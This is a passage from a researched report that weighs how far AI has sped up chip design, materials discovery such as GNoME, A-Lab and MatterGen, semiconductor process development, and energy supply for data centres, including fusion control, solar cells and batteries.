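Jalapeño's nine months from initial design to tape-out are also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time for this type of chip at one and a half to two years, which would make the project at least twice as fast. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratories for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Tom's Hardware also points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. AI may have saved months, but the total time is not enough to determine how many.

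Engineers outside OpenAI describe AI as a productive assistant that needs a lot of direction. "There is still a lot of human guidance," says Sagar Karandikar, one of ArchAgent's developers. In his project, people supplied the ideas and the language model worked out the details. Markov says that AI increases what design teams produce without making them smaller, and doubts that success in a handful of cases will always carry over to others. These accounts are consistent with a rapid improvement in selected AMD blocks, where the task was clear and the checks were strong, but they make it risky to assume the same speedup for a whole chip.

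Progress in the rest of the work may depend on data that AI developers cannot easily obtain. Lee and colleagues point out that programmers have published billions of lines of code, while chip companies keep their designs, bug reports and timing analyses secret. Much of what experienced engineers know is not written down. Nvidia can train specialised models on its own records, and OpenAI gains access to design tools through Synopsys. But the companies say that GPT-Synopsys will not be trained on customers' data, which excludes most of the designs that could improve it.

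## Can AI bring new materials and processes into chip factories?

Chip designers can use only the transistors, wires and insulators that factories can make. Improving these takes new materials or processes, and a computer alone can rarely show whether an idea works. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where software can check each step of a proof. Testing a recipe for a new compound takes a laboratory and often weeks.

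### How AI searches for new crystals

Most of the work so far concerns crystals, whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. A crystal tends to break down if other compounds of the same elements, mixed in the right proportions, have less energy. Researchers therefore calculate

Δ = E − E_mix

where E is the crystal's energy per atom and E_mix is the lowest energy per atom that competing compounds can reach. A negative Δ means that the crystal is stable. Barium titanate, a common capacitor material, has 262 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) less energy per atom than the two oxides that react to form it. The stable compounds together form what researchers call the convex hull, and an unstable crystal lies above it.

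The standard way to calculate a crystal's energy is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation that can take hours for one crystal. Predictive AI models trained on DFT results estimate the energy of a new crystal in a fraction of a second, so researchers need DFT only for the most promising candidates. Similar models estimate properties such as stiffness or electrical behaviour. Generative models propose crystals that no database contains, and automated laboratories try to make them.

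A negative Δ does not guarantee that a crystal will form. According to Pires and colleagues, standard DFT energies are typically off by tens of meV per atom, about as large as the stability margin of most compounds. The test also rejects real materials. Schlesinger and Bartel (2026) cite a finding that only about half of experimentally reported compounds in a leading crystal database are stable by this measure.

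Heat is another source of error, because the calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero. In a furnace, two similar elements may share the same positions at random instead of each keeping to its own. For an equal mixture, this disorder lowers the free energy by

T × k × ln 2

per shared position, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 K this comes to about 60 meV. If half of the atoms sit on shared positions, the ordered crystal needs an advantage of roughly 30 meV per atom to form anyway. Many predicted compounds have less.

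### GNoME and the A-Lab

Google DeepMind's GNoME made this kind of search famous. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system produced more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals, for example by swapping elements. A neural network estimated their energies, DFT calculations checked the most promising ones, and the results trained the network for the next round. At first, fewer than 6% of the structures checked with DFT were stable. After six rounds, more than 80% were, so a much smaller share of these compute-intensive calculations was wasted on unstable structures.

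GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many of these also competed with each other for stability, which left 381,000 new ones on the convex hull. Google DeepMind later relaxed the stability limit slightly, and *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) counts 554,054 entries in the public file.

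Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures. This is good evidence that the method can find real crystals, but those materials would exist without it. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found 17 structures in the public file that experimenters had made recently.

The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" for proposals that were new, credible and useful at the same time. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 published GNoME entries with crystals reported since 1980. Only 3.6% used a combination of elements that also appears in the newer experimental record, but 76.8% combined their elements in familiar proportions. GNoME therefore mostly proposed unfamiliar combinations of elements in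 familiar proportions, at least in this sample, which Google DeepMind had selected by a rule it did not fully describe.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was meant to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab chose ingredients using published recipes, heated the powders, and identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. If an attempt failed, the software planned another. The team reported that the lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

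Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known materials in which elements shared positions at random, but the software had matched them to ordered crystals. Other scientists had already reported most of the rest.

Szymanski and colleagues' 2026 *Author Correction* confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. It explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected article is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

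The A-Lab therefore showed that robots can plan and carry out syntheses, which is useful even if the product is already known. Its claim to novelty failed partly because it lacked a quick way to check whether a material was new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that took a few seconds to find close matches among known crystals for all 43 A-Lab products it examined. Often the only difference was that one element had replaced another.

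### Do newer predictions hold up?

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals directly. It starts with random atoms in random positions and removes the disorder step by step, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. A user can ask for certain elements or for a property such as stiffness. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) checked 1,024 of its crystals with DFT. About 75% were within 100 meV per atom of the convex hull, but only 3% were below it.

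For a laboratory test, researchers generated 8,192 candidates at each of four target stiffnesses. Filtering reduced these 32,768 candidates to 75, from which experts picked four, and the laboratory managed to make one. It was an oxide of tantalum and chromium with a measured stiffness of up to 169 gigapascals, compared with a target of 200.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this one success was a known material. His analysis of the same X-ray data gives a composition close to that of a compound chemists first reported in 1971. That compound is slightly stiffer, at 181 gigapascals. It was also in the data set MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty. Apart from some iron oxides, however, Juelsholt could not match MatterGen's other published predictions to known compounds.

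The most informative recent test was independent of any one company's system. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) selected 34 compounds that large public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and compared the products with the predicted structures. Three products were new compounds with a predicted structure. A fourth had a previously unreported structure, but not the one listed as most stable in the databases. Ten were disordered versions of the predicted structures.

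The failures were partly predictable. A simple model that estimates the risk of disorder from the chemical formula gave the three successes a risk of 20% or less, and nine of the ten disordered products a risk above 50%. Screening candidates with such a model takes almost no compute, so the success rate of 3 in 34 could rise quickly.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also compare earlier tests, whose results varied widely. Gautier and colleagues had the best result, making 15 of 16 predicted compounds. They used DFT and analogies with known compounds, and stayed within one family that chemists understood well. Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 database targets, but 6 of those 7 were already in the literature.

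| Test | Compounds attempted | Made, by the researchers' own count | New, with a predicted structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| A-Lab | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| MatterGen | 4 | 1 | None, according to Juelsholt |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | At most 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3 |

None of these tests showed that a new compound was useful in a chip. Only MatterGen's test targeted a particular property, and the known compound did better on it.

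General-purpose AI agents may help choose which materials to make. Pires and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to their database of about 15 million calculations and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions, then asked it for an untried solar-cell material. It proposed one in less than five minutes, after rejecting a promising candidate because forming it would release only 6 meV per atom, too little to prevent disorder. The team checked the proposed material's electronic properties by calculation but did not report making it. The reaction table alone is also a poor guide to synthesis, because ranking recipes by the energy they release was worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists use.

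Automated laboratories have been more convincing at improving a known kind of material. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a system of four robotic modules that carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals. Rainbow optimised their brightness and colour purity at six target colours, then scaled up the synthesis 30-fold. It could measure success directly after each attempt, and success did not depend on the crystals being new.

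### The disowned evidence on productivity

MIT says a high-profile study of AI in materials science used data that cannot be trusted. The November 2024 paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, seemed for a few months to be excellent evidence that AI makes materials scientists more productive. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025) summarises its claims: 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

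MIT disowned the paper in May 2025 after an internal review. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had acknowledged in a footnote, say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". They add that student privacy laws and MIT policy prohibit disclosing the review's outcome. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*, still repeats a market research firm's claim that AI-assisted researchers make 44% more material discoveries, the same figure as in the disowned paper.

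The remaining evidence is mostly about speed. Radical AI's laboratory can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day, and the A-Lab made its 36 compounds in 17 days. No human team worked on the same problem for comparison, so these figures don't show whether the laboratories reach a useful material sooner than people would. An experiment in chip manufacturing, described below, included that comparison.

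### What materials do chips need?

These laboratories produce powders and lumps, but a chip factory needs a new material to form a smooth film, often only a few nanometres thick, on a wafer 30 centimetres across. Once the transistors are in place, processing has to stay below about 400 °C to avoid damaging them. Di Gianluca and colleagues heated their three new compounds at 1,000 °C for a week, so even a successful synthesis may be little help in working out how to make the film.

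Wiring is a good example of a problem that suits computer screening. Copper conducts very well in thick wires, but in thin ones the electrons keep hitting the surfaces. For a film of thickness d, the resistivity is roughly

ρ ≈ ρ₀ × (1 + 3λ / 8d)

where ρ₀ is the resistivity of a thick piece and λ is the distance an electron travels between collisions. In copper λ is about 39 nanometres, so a film of 15 nanometres has about twice the normal resistivity. A metal with a higher ρ₀ can conduct better at small widths if its λ is short enough, which is why chipmakers are interested in ruthenium and molybdenum.

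Researchers can calculate ρ₀ and λ for thousands of crystals before making any. But the formula leaves out the boundaries between crystal grains, which also scatter electrons, and the barrier layers that take up space around a copper wire. In 2025, a Stanford team reported from experiments that niobium phosphide, a compound chemists already knew, conducts better than copper in films thinner than about five nanometres.

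Stacking memory directly on top of processors would shorten the distance data has to travel, but the insulating layers trap heat. The start-up Discovered Materials tested whether language models could find insulators that conduct heat better. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, all seven models found candidates that passed the computer checks, averaging between 1.3 and 4.0 per run, but only one candidate from any of the models had a plausible synthesis route. The company says it is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory. The benchmark is the company's own, but the drop from many calculated materials to one that might be practical agrees with the independent tests.

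AI has greatly lengthened the list of possible two-dimensional semiconductors, sheets a few atoms thick that could replace silicon in very small transistors. Merchant and colleagues report that GNoME's additions raised the number of stable layered crystals from about 1,000 to about 52,000. The review *Low-Dimensional Materials* summarises a more selective search, which screened more than 150,000 crystals and found 3,057 two-dimensional ones. Of these, 887 may peel into thin sheets and were missing from the reference databases for two-dimensional materials.

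Engineers already had promising sheets before these searches, but they have struggled to grow them evenly across a wafer and connect them to metal without high resistance. Finding more candidate materials does little to solve either problem. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* includes a project that used machine learning to look for suitable electrodes, which is closer to the problems holding the technology back.

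Resists, the light-sensitive coatings that record a chip's pattern, are a harder target for AI because they are usually not crystals, so GNoME and MatterGen do not apply. They are difficult to improve because extreme ultraviolet light delivers few photons. Its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older technology, so each photon carries about 14 times as much energy and the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. If a small spot absorbs N photons on average, the number varies randomly by about 1/√N, which is 2.7% for 1,400 photons but 10% for 100. A more sensitive resist lets the machine expose wafers faster but makes the edges of the pattern rougher. AI could search for molecules that allow faster exposure with less roughness, but companies keep most of the relevant data secret and tests require scarce exposure machines.

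### Tuning the process

Chipmakers can also improve the processes they use on existing materials. *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development* explains that engineers still develop plasma etching processes largely by hand. Etching removes material to form the shapes of transistors and memory cells. Engineers adjust settings such as gas flow, pressure and power until the result on the wafer is acceptable. Each new combination of layers needs its own recipe, and test wafers are expensive, so algorithms have little data to learn from. In one case study in Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and engineering expertise in the fab*, machine time and measurements alone cost more than $100,000.

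Lam Research, which makes etching machines, turned the problem into a game. Engineers and algorithms chose settings for a simulated etching process, paid for each test, and tried to reach the same target as cheaply as possible. Lam Research gives the following costs:

| Who developed the process | Cost to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | $739,000 |
| Experienced engineer alone | $105,000 |
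| Engineer first, then algorithm | $52,000 |

The summary in Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers* reports that the engineers did better early on, while the algorithms were much more efficient close to the target. This makes sense because an engineer knows roughly what more power or pressure will do, while an algorithm without that knowledge has to pay for tests to find out. Near the target, many small adjustments affect each other, and a statistical model can account for these interactions better than an engineer can. The timing of the handover mattered because an algorithm that takes over too early has too little data, and an engineer who continues too long wastes money on fine-tuning.

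Unlike data on AI companies, this result helps show whether AI can replace physical experiments in chip research. In this game, a good division of labour between engineer and algorithm cut spending on experiments by about half, but the algorithm was very wasteful without an engineer's guidance. Lam's Gottscho cautions in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* that the simulated process is "not precisely predictive" of a real one.

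The experiment also dates from 2023 and used statistical algorithms that started with no knowledge of etching. A current language model might supply some of what the engineer knew and make it much cheaper to use an algorithm alone, but the saving can't be estimated from these results. Lam said in *AI for IC process technology development* (2023) that it was applying the lessons in its own development work.

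Lithography, the printing of patterns on the wafer, uses AI more routinely. Light spreads as it passes the mask that carries the pattern, so engineers distort the mask to make the printed shapes come out right. Calculating these distortions for a whole chip takes enormous amounts of computation. In March 2024 Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting Nvidia's software for this task into production. Nvidia claimed that 350 systems with its H100 processors could replace 40,000 conventional ones, and that a generative AI model could further double the speed by proposing a nearly finished mask for conventional software to correct. AI chips thus help make their successors, although most of the claimed gain comes from faster hardware rather than AI.

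In yield control, factories use machine learning to sort microscope images of defects, to predict measurements from a machine's sensors, and to notice when equipment starts to drift. The benefit can be large for AI chips because they are so big. A simple formula for the share of chips without defects is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of serious defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With D = 0.1 and an area of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print at once, 45% of the chips are free of defects. If AI helped to reduce defects by a fifth, the share would rise to 53%, giving 17% more good chips from the same wafers. At the usual pace, a 17% gain in price-performance takes about six months.

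The actual benefit would be smaller because manufacturers already sell many imperfect chips with the faulty parts switched off, and much of an AI processor's cost comes from memory and packaging. Yield also cannot exceed 100%, so these gains eventually run out. But factories can improve yield with the machines they already have, which makes this one of the quickest ways for AI to increase the supply of chips.

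### How long did hafnium oxide take?

The replacement of the transistor's main insulator shows how slowly even a known material can reach production. A transistor's gate controls the current through an insulating layer, and for decades that layer was silicon dioxide. The gate's control depends on the capacitance per unit of area:

C = k × ε₀ / t

Here t is the layer's thickness, ε₀ is a constant, and k describes how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Manufacturers raised the capacitance, C, by making the layer thinner. By the early 2000s, it was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five layers of atoms, and electrons leaked through it. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9, while hafnium oxide has a k of about 20. A hafnium oxide layer can therefore be about six nanometres thick and have the same capacitance, so far fewer electrons get through.

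Chemists had known hafnium oxide for decades. In 1996 the materials scientists Hubbard and Schlom used tables of thermodynamic data to work out which simple oxides might touch hot silicon without reacting, and hafnium oxide was on their short list. Intel announced a working combination of a high-k insulator and metal gates in November 2003, and launched the first processors with it in November 2007, about 11 years after the short list.

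| Stage | What had to happen | What AI could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, by 1996 | Rule out oxides that react with silicon | Check far more compounds, though this step was already quick |
| Working transistor, 1996–2003 | Find gate metals that suit the insulator, keep electrons moving fast, grow even films | Simulate interfaces, choose better experiments, tune recipes |
| Production, 2003–2007 | Fit the new layers into the whole process, test reliability, raise yield | Tune individual steps and find defects sooner |

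Much of the difficulty came from the neighbouring materials. Gates at the time were made of silicon, which interacted badly with hafnium oxide and made the transistors hard to switch. Vibrations in the new insulator also slowed the electrons beneath it. Metal gates helped with both problems, but the two types of transistor on a chip needed different metals, and Intel had to add the metal after the hottest steps of the process.

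A system like GNoME would have saved almost none of the 11 years, since the right material was on the list at the start. If AI had halved the seven years of development, the product would have arrived after seven and a half years. Also halving the four years of preparation for production would have cut the total to five and a half. That is harder, because engineers have to run reliability tests on real devices and a change in one step can upset many others. New factories also add delays.

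Stability filters can exclude materials that chipmakers want. One form of hafnium oxide is attractive for memory because it keeps its electric polarisation when the power is off, but it typically has about 50 meV per atom more energy than the most stable form. GNoME's public list would leave it out because the list's limit is 1 meV. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) therefore set MatterGen a target of about 100 meV when generating oxides of hafnium and zirconium.

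The gap between a known material and a production recipe is starting to attract attention. In June 2026, Singapore announced a $10 million laboratory that will use AI to run thousands of rapid experiments and generate recipes for mass production, including for semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* (2026). In 1996, the most valuable prediction about hafnium oxide would have been that it would not work with silicon gates but would work with gates made of particular metals.

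## Can AI-assisted science supply more energy for computing?

A data centre can't use better chips without enough electricity to run them. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of an International Energy Agency report, says that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. According to Our World in Data, data centres account for 1.5% of the world's electricity use and 5% of use in the United States. The Energy Institute, a professional body, has a much higher estimate of 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

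In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). AI-optimised facilities account for about 75% of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Tom's Hardware) puts the power capacity of all of today's data centres at 120 gigawatts (GW) and adds another 120 GW by 2030, with about 90 GW of that addition for AI. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) extends the recent trend and gets 100 GW for AI in the United States alone. The IEA is more cautious because it expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to slow construction.

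The IEA's earlier report projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. If compute per watt also keeps growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, as the record sites suggest, compute could reach roughly 16 times its starting level after five years, growing by a factor of 1.7 a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so the projection implies much slower growth in compute unless chip efficiency improves faster.

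### Cheaper electricity or more of it?

In a model by Epoch AI, a typical American AI data centre with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with servers and buildings paid off over their lifetimes. The inputs to the model imply a yearly electricity bill of

1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $590 million

where 1.14 allows for cooling and other overheads, and 0.71 is the average utilisation. Electricity is therefore about 7% of the cost. If operators replaced the servers every three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion and electricity's share would fall to 4.5%.

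If electricity is a share s of the total cost, making it free would multiply the compute that a dollar buys by

1 / (1 − s)

Free electricity would increase compute per dollar by 11% if electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of computing, and by 7.5% if it makes up 7%. Even the larger gain is modest, since chips usually improve by that much in about four months.

The calculation changes if power is rationed. An H100 processor is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. One extra megawatt can therefore support about 570 H100s. The table applies Epoch AI's cost model to a developer who already uses all the power at a 1,000 MW site and has no other source.

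| Change | Yearly cost | Compute | Compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity becomes free, but the limit stays at 1,000 MW | −7% | No change | +7.5% |
| Another 1,000 MW at the usual price | +100% | +100% | No change |
| Another 1,000 MW at three times the usual price | +114% | +100% | −6.5% |

An AI developer who is short of power should care less about the price of a new energy source than about how soon it arrives and how many megawatts it supplies. Doubling the power supply would double compute at the developer's site, even if the power were expensive. Free electricity would save money, but the savings could not buy more compute there without additional power.

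Developers already behave this way. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, put the cost of an on-site power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt. They say selling AI inference can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt each year, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on this market. The revenue figure must be a best case, because all the AI chips sold by 2025 would need roughly 30 GW, which at that rate would bring in $3 trillion a year, far more than AI companies earn. But even a tenth of the revenue would cover the plant in less than a year.

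It is less clear how often power is the limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes a severe near-term supply crunch. Works in Progress, a magazine, argues that there is no shortage of energy and that the problem is connecting data centres and power plants to the grid. Ostrovsky thinks operators who can pay for chips can probably also pay for power. These views are compatible, because a country can have enough electricity while a particular site waits years for a connection. That site will benefit from a generator next door but not from a discovery that makes electricity cheaper elsewhere on the grid.

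For now that generator usually burns gas. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the IEA expects gas to provide about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal to provide about half for China's AI data centres. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for equipment to generate power on site at AI data centres. Any energy technology that AI-assisted science produces will have to compete with engines and turbines that companies can already order, although these have long waiting lists too.

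### What a fusion plasma needs from its controller

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must be hotter than 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and magnetic fields can hold it away from the chamber walls. The most developed machine for this is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnet coils.

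Physicists measure success by the gain

Q = fusion power / external heating power

Suppose a fusion plant converts heat into electricity at 40% efficiency, and half of the electricity for its heating systems reaches the plasma. For each megawatt of heating that reaches the plasma, the plant uses 2 MW of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) MW, where Q is the ratio of fusion power to heating power. It breaks even at Q = 4, before counting the electricity for magnets, pumps and cooling. The highest Q that a tokamak has reached with real fusion fuel is about 0.67, at the Joint European Torus in Britain in 1997. Laser experiments in California have exceeded 1 since 2022, but the lasers use far more energy than the fuel releases.

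A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but it can slip up or down within milliseconds, so the controller has to keep adjusting the coil voltages. The controller must also hold the plasma's current and shape at their targets, avoid instabilities, spread the escaping heat over the wall, and shut the plasma down gently. If control fails, the plasma can collapse in a few milliseconds. In a large machine, the heat and magnetic forces from such a collapse, called a disruption, could cause serious damage.

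Engineers traditionally design separate control loops for the plasma's position, current and shape, which can take considerable work for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici, Buchli and colleagues (2022) replaced these loops with a single neural network. They trained it in a simulator using reinforcement learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and then ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

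DeepMind's follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, reported up to 65% better plasma shape accuracy and at least three times faster training. This made it easier to try new plasma shapes, but the experiments did not increase fusion power. The TCV tokamak does not use tritium, and its plasmas last only a few seconds.

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, a Princeton-led team (Seo, Kim, Jalalvand and colleagues, 2024) went beyond shape control to address an instability in which the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma tear and reconnect. Heat then leaks out, and a disruption may follow. The team trained one network on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to estimate the risk of tearing. A second network learned to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure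 high and the risk below a limit. The system could forecast the instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which is enough time to act.

A power plant would be harder to control. One fifth of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion goes into helium nuclei, which heat the plasma. At Q = 10 they supply two thirds of the heating, and operators directly control only the remaining third. A new machine also has no past experiments for training a controller, and its owners can't risk many disruptions to collect the data. AI controllers for the first plants will therefore depend on simulators that nobody has tested against a plasma heated mostly by fusion.

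### What AI has added since

Much of the later work is on simulation and design. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. CFS uses TORAX, DeepMind's fast open-source simulator, to plan how to run the machine. The partners also want to use reinforcement learning to find efficient operating strategies and to spread exhaust heat. Google has invested in CFS and agreed to buy 200 MW from its first power plant, so it has an interest in presenting the project as promising.

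Researchers from CFS and two American national laboratories also developed HEAT-ML, an AI tool that calculates which parts of SPARC's inner wall lie in the "magnetic shadow" of other parts and escape the most intense heat. It takes milliseconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a conventional calculation, but covers only 15 tiles in one part of the machine. Designers can now compare far more wall shapes, though this calculation was never the slowest step in building a tokamak.

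Another Princeton-led project, Diag2Diag, reconstructs detailed plasma measurements from other sensors' data. This could be useful in a power plant, where radiation and lack of space will limit the number of instruments. The team tested it on data from DIII-D, so a new machine would again be a harder test.

In January 2026 CFS announced that it was working with Nvidia and Siemens on a digital twin, or detailed computer model, of SPARC. The company predicted that the twin would compress years of manual experimentation into weeks, but SPARC had not yet produced a plasma. The measured results come from existing tokamaks. They show better control of individual plasmas, but they don't show that a power plant will be built sooner.

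### Obstacles that are not control problems

The neutrons from fusion carry four fifths of its energy and knock atoms in the reactor wall out of place. Over a few years in a power plant, they could displace each atom dozens of times, making the metal swell or become brittle. An AI system can suggest more resistant alloys, but researchers need an intense source of fusion neutrons to test them properly. Europe is building one in Spain. Even with a good list of candidates, irradiating them takes years.

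Tritium is scarce because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years. A plant that produces 1 GW of fusion power for a year burns about 56 kilograms, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. The plant must therefore make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs neutrons. It has to recover slightly more tritium than it burns, and nobody has yet demonstrated the complete cycle.

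Exhaust heat is partly a control problem, since a controller can move or cool the region where the plasma touches the wall. But cooled metal surfaces can withstand only about 10 MW per square metre for long periods. Without measures to spread the heat, the exhaust of a compact plant could deliver several times that much.

The cost of fusion power depends heavily on how much of the time the plant runs. Suppose a plant costs $10,000 per kilowatt to build and its owners have to recover 8% of this each year. The construction cost alone comes to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour if the plant runs 80% of the time, and 23 cents if frequent repairs reduce this to 40%. These figures are illustrative because no commercial fusion plant exists. Epoch AI's data centre pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Paying 23 cents instead would raise its total yearly cost by about 12%, which a developer with no other source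 of power might accept.

### When could fusion deliver?

In January 2026, CFS expected to start operating SPARC in 2027 and to supply 400 MW from its first power plant, ARC, in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion, which compresses plasma in short pulses instead of using a tokamak, began work on a plant in Washington State in 2025. It aims to start supplying Microsoft in 2028 and to reach at least 50 MW after a year. In an October 2025 roadmap, the US Department of Energy (DOE) set a goal of commercial fusion power by the mid-2030s.

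Earlier dates give reason for caution:

| Milestone | Earlier date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma at ITER, the international tokamak in France | 2016, according to the 2006 plan | A 2024 plan moved the start of research to 2034 |
| SPARC begins operating | 2025 | By January 2026 the date was 2027 |
| Helion's prototype Polaris produces net electricity | 2024 | Polaris only began operating at the end of 2024 |
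| Lockheed Martin builds a compact prototype | About 2019, according to its 2014 announcement | No power-producing prototype appeared |

In 2006, ITER expected to produce its first plasma within ten years, but in 2024 it was still ten years from starting research. Part of the latest delay came from faulty surfaces on its vacuum vessel and cracked cooling pipes, which no plasma controller could have prevented. Private companies may well be faster because they build smaller machines with stronger magnets. AI control mainly shortens the experiments after a machine is running, but many of fusion's delays came before that stage.

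Even if Helion and CFS finished their fusion plants on schedule, the two plants would supply 450 MW, or 0.5% of the 90 GW that AI data centres are expected to add by 2030. Fusion can contribute much more only after companies learn to build plants in large numbers, which would take until at least the late 2030s on these schedules.

### Solar cells and batteries

Solar power is growing so fast that what AI might add to the energy supply looks small in comparison. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar output will increase by more than 600 TWh every year through 2030. That annual increase is larger than the roughly 515 TWh that data centres are expected to add to electricity demand over five years. However, solar panels generate nothing at night, and the new ones may be far from the data centres.

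AI has helped to improve perovskite solar cells, which use a cheap crystalline material and can be layered on top of silicon cells. In *Inverse design workflow discovers hole-transport materials tailored for perovskite solar cells*, Wu, Torresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) searched for molecules that carry charge out of the cell. After making and testing about 150 molecules, they produced a cell with an efficiency of 26.2%, about two percentage points above their reference cell. A panel with that gain would produce roughly 8% more electricity from the same area. But the result comes from small laboratory cells, and perovskites degrade faster than silicon, whose panels usually last 25 years or more. Large deliveries are therefore more likely in the 2030s than in this decade.

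The time saved has been measured more clearly in battery research. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover, Jin and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to charge batteries in ten minutes without wearing them out quickly. Their program predicted each battery's lifetime from its first charging cycles and used the predictions to choose the next tests. It compared 224 charging methods in 16 days, while testing them all to the end would have taken more than 500 days. This 30-fold speedup applies to one stage of development, where most of the time is spent waiting for test results.

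New battery materials face the same difficulties as new materials for chips. In 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that AI and conventional simulation had narrowed 32 million candidates to 18 in about 80 hours. The laboratory made a working battery with a material that needed up to 70% less lithium, but a prototype is still far from a product that survives thousands of charging cycles.

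Data centres will need many batteries because the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres to install 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. These can also help a site draw less power from the grid when demand is high. Most will use battery types already in production, so AI-designed materials are unlikely to matter much by 2030.

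### Heat from rocks and reactors

An enhanced geothermal plant pumps water through hot rock that engineers have fractured, so it can operate in places without natural hot springs. Its output is steady, which suits data centres. Fervo Energy planned to start supplying 100 MW from its Cape Station site in Utah in 2026 and to reach 500 MW by 2028. The company cut its drilling times sharply, mainly with techniques and drill bits from the oil and gas industry.

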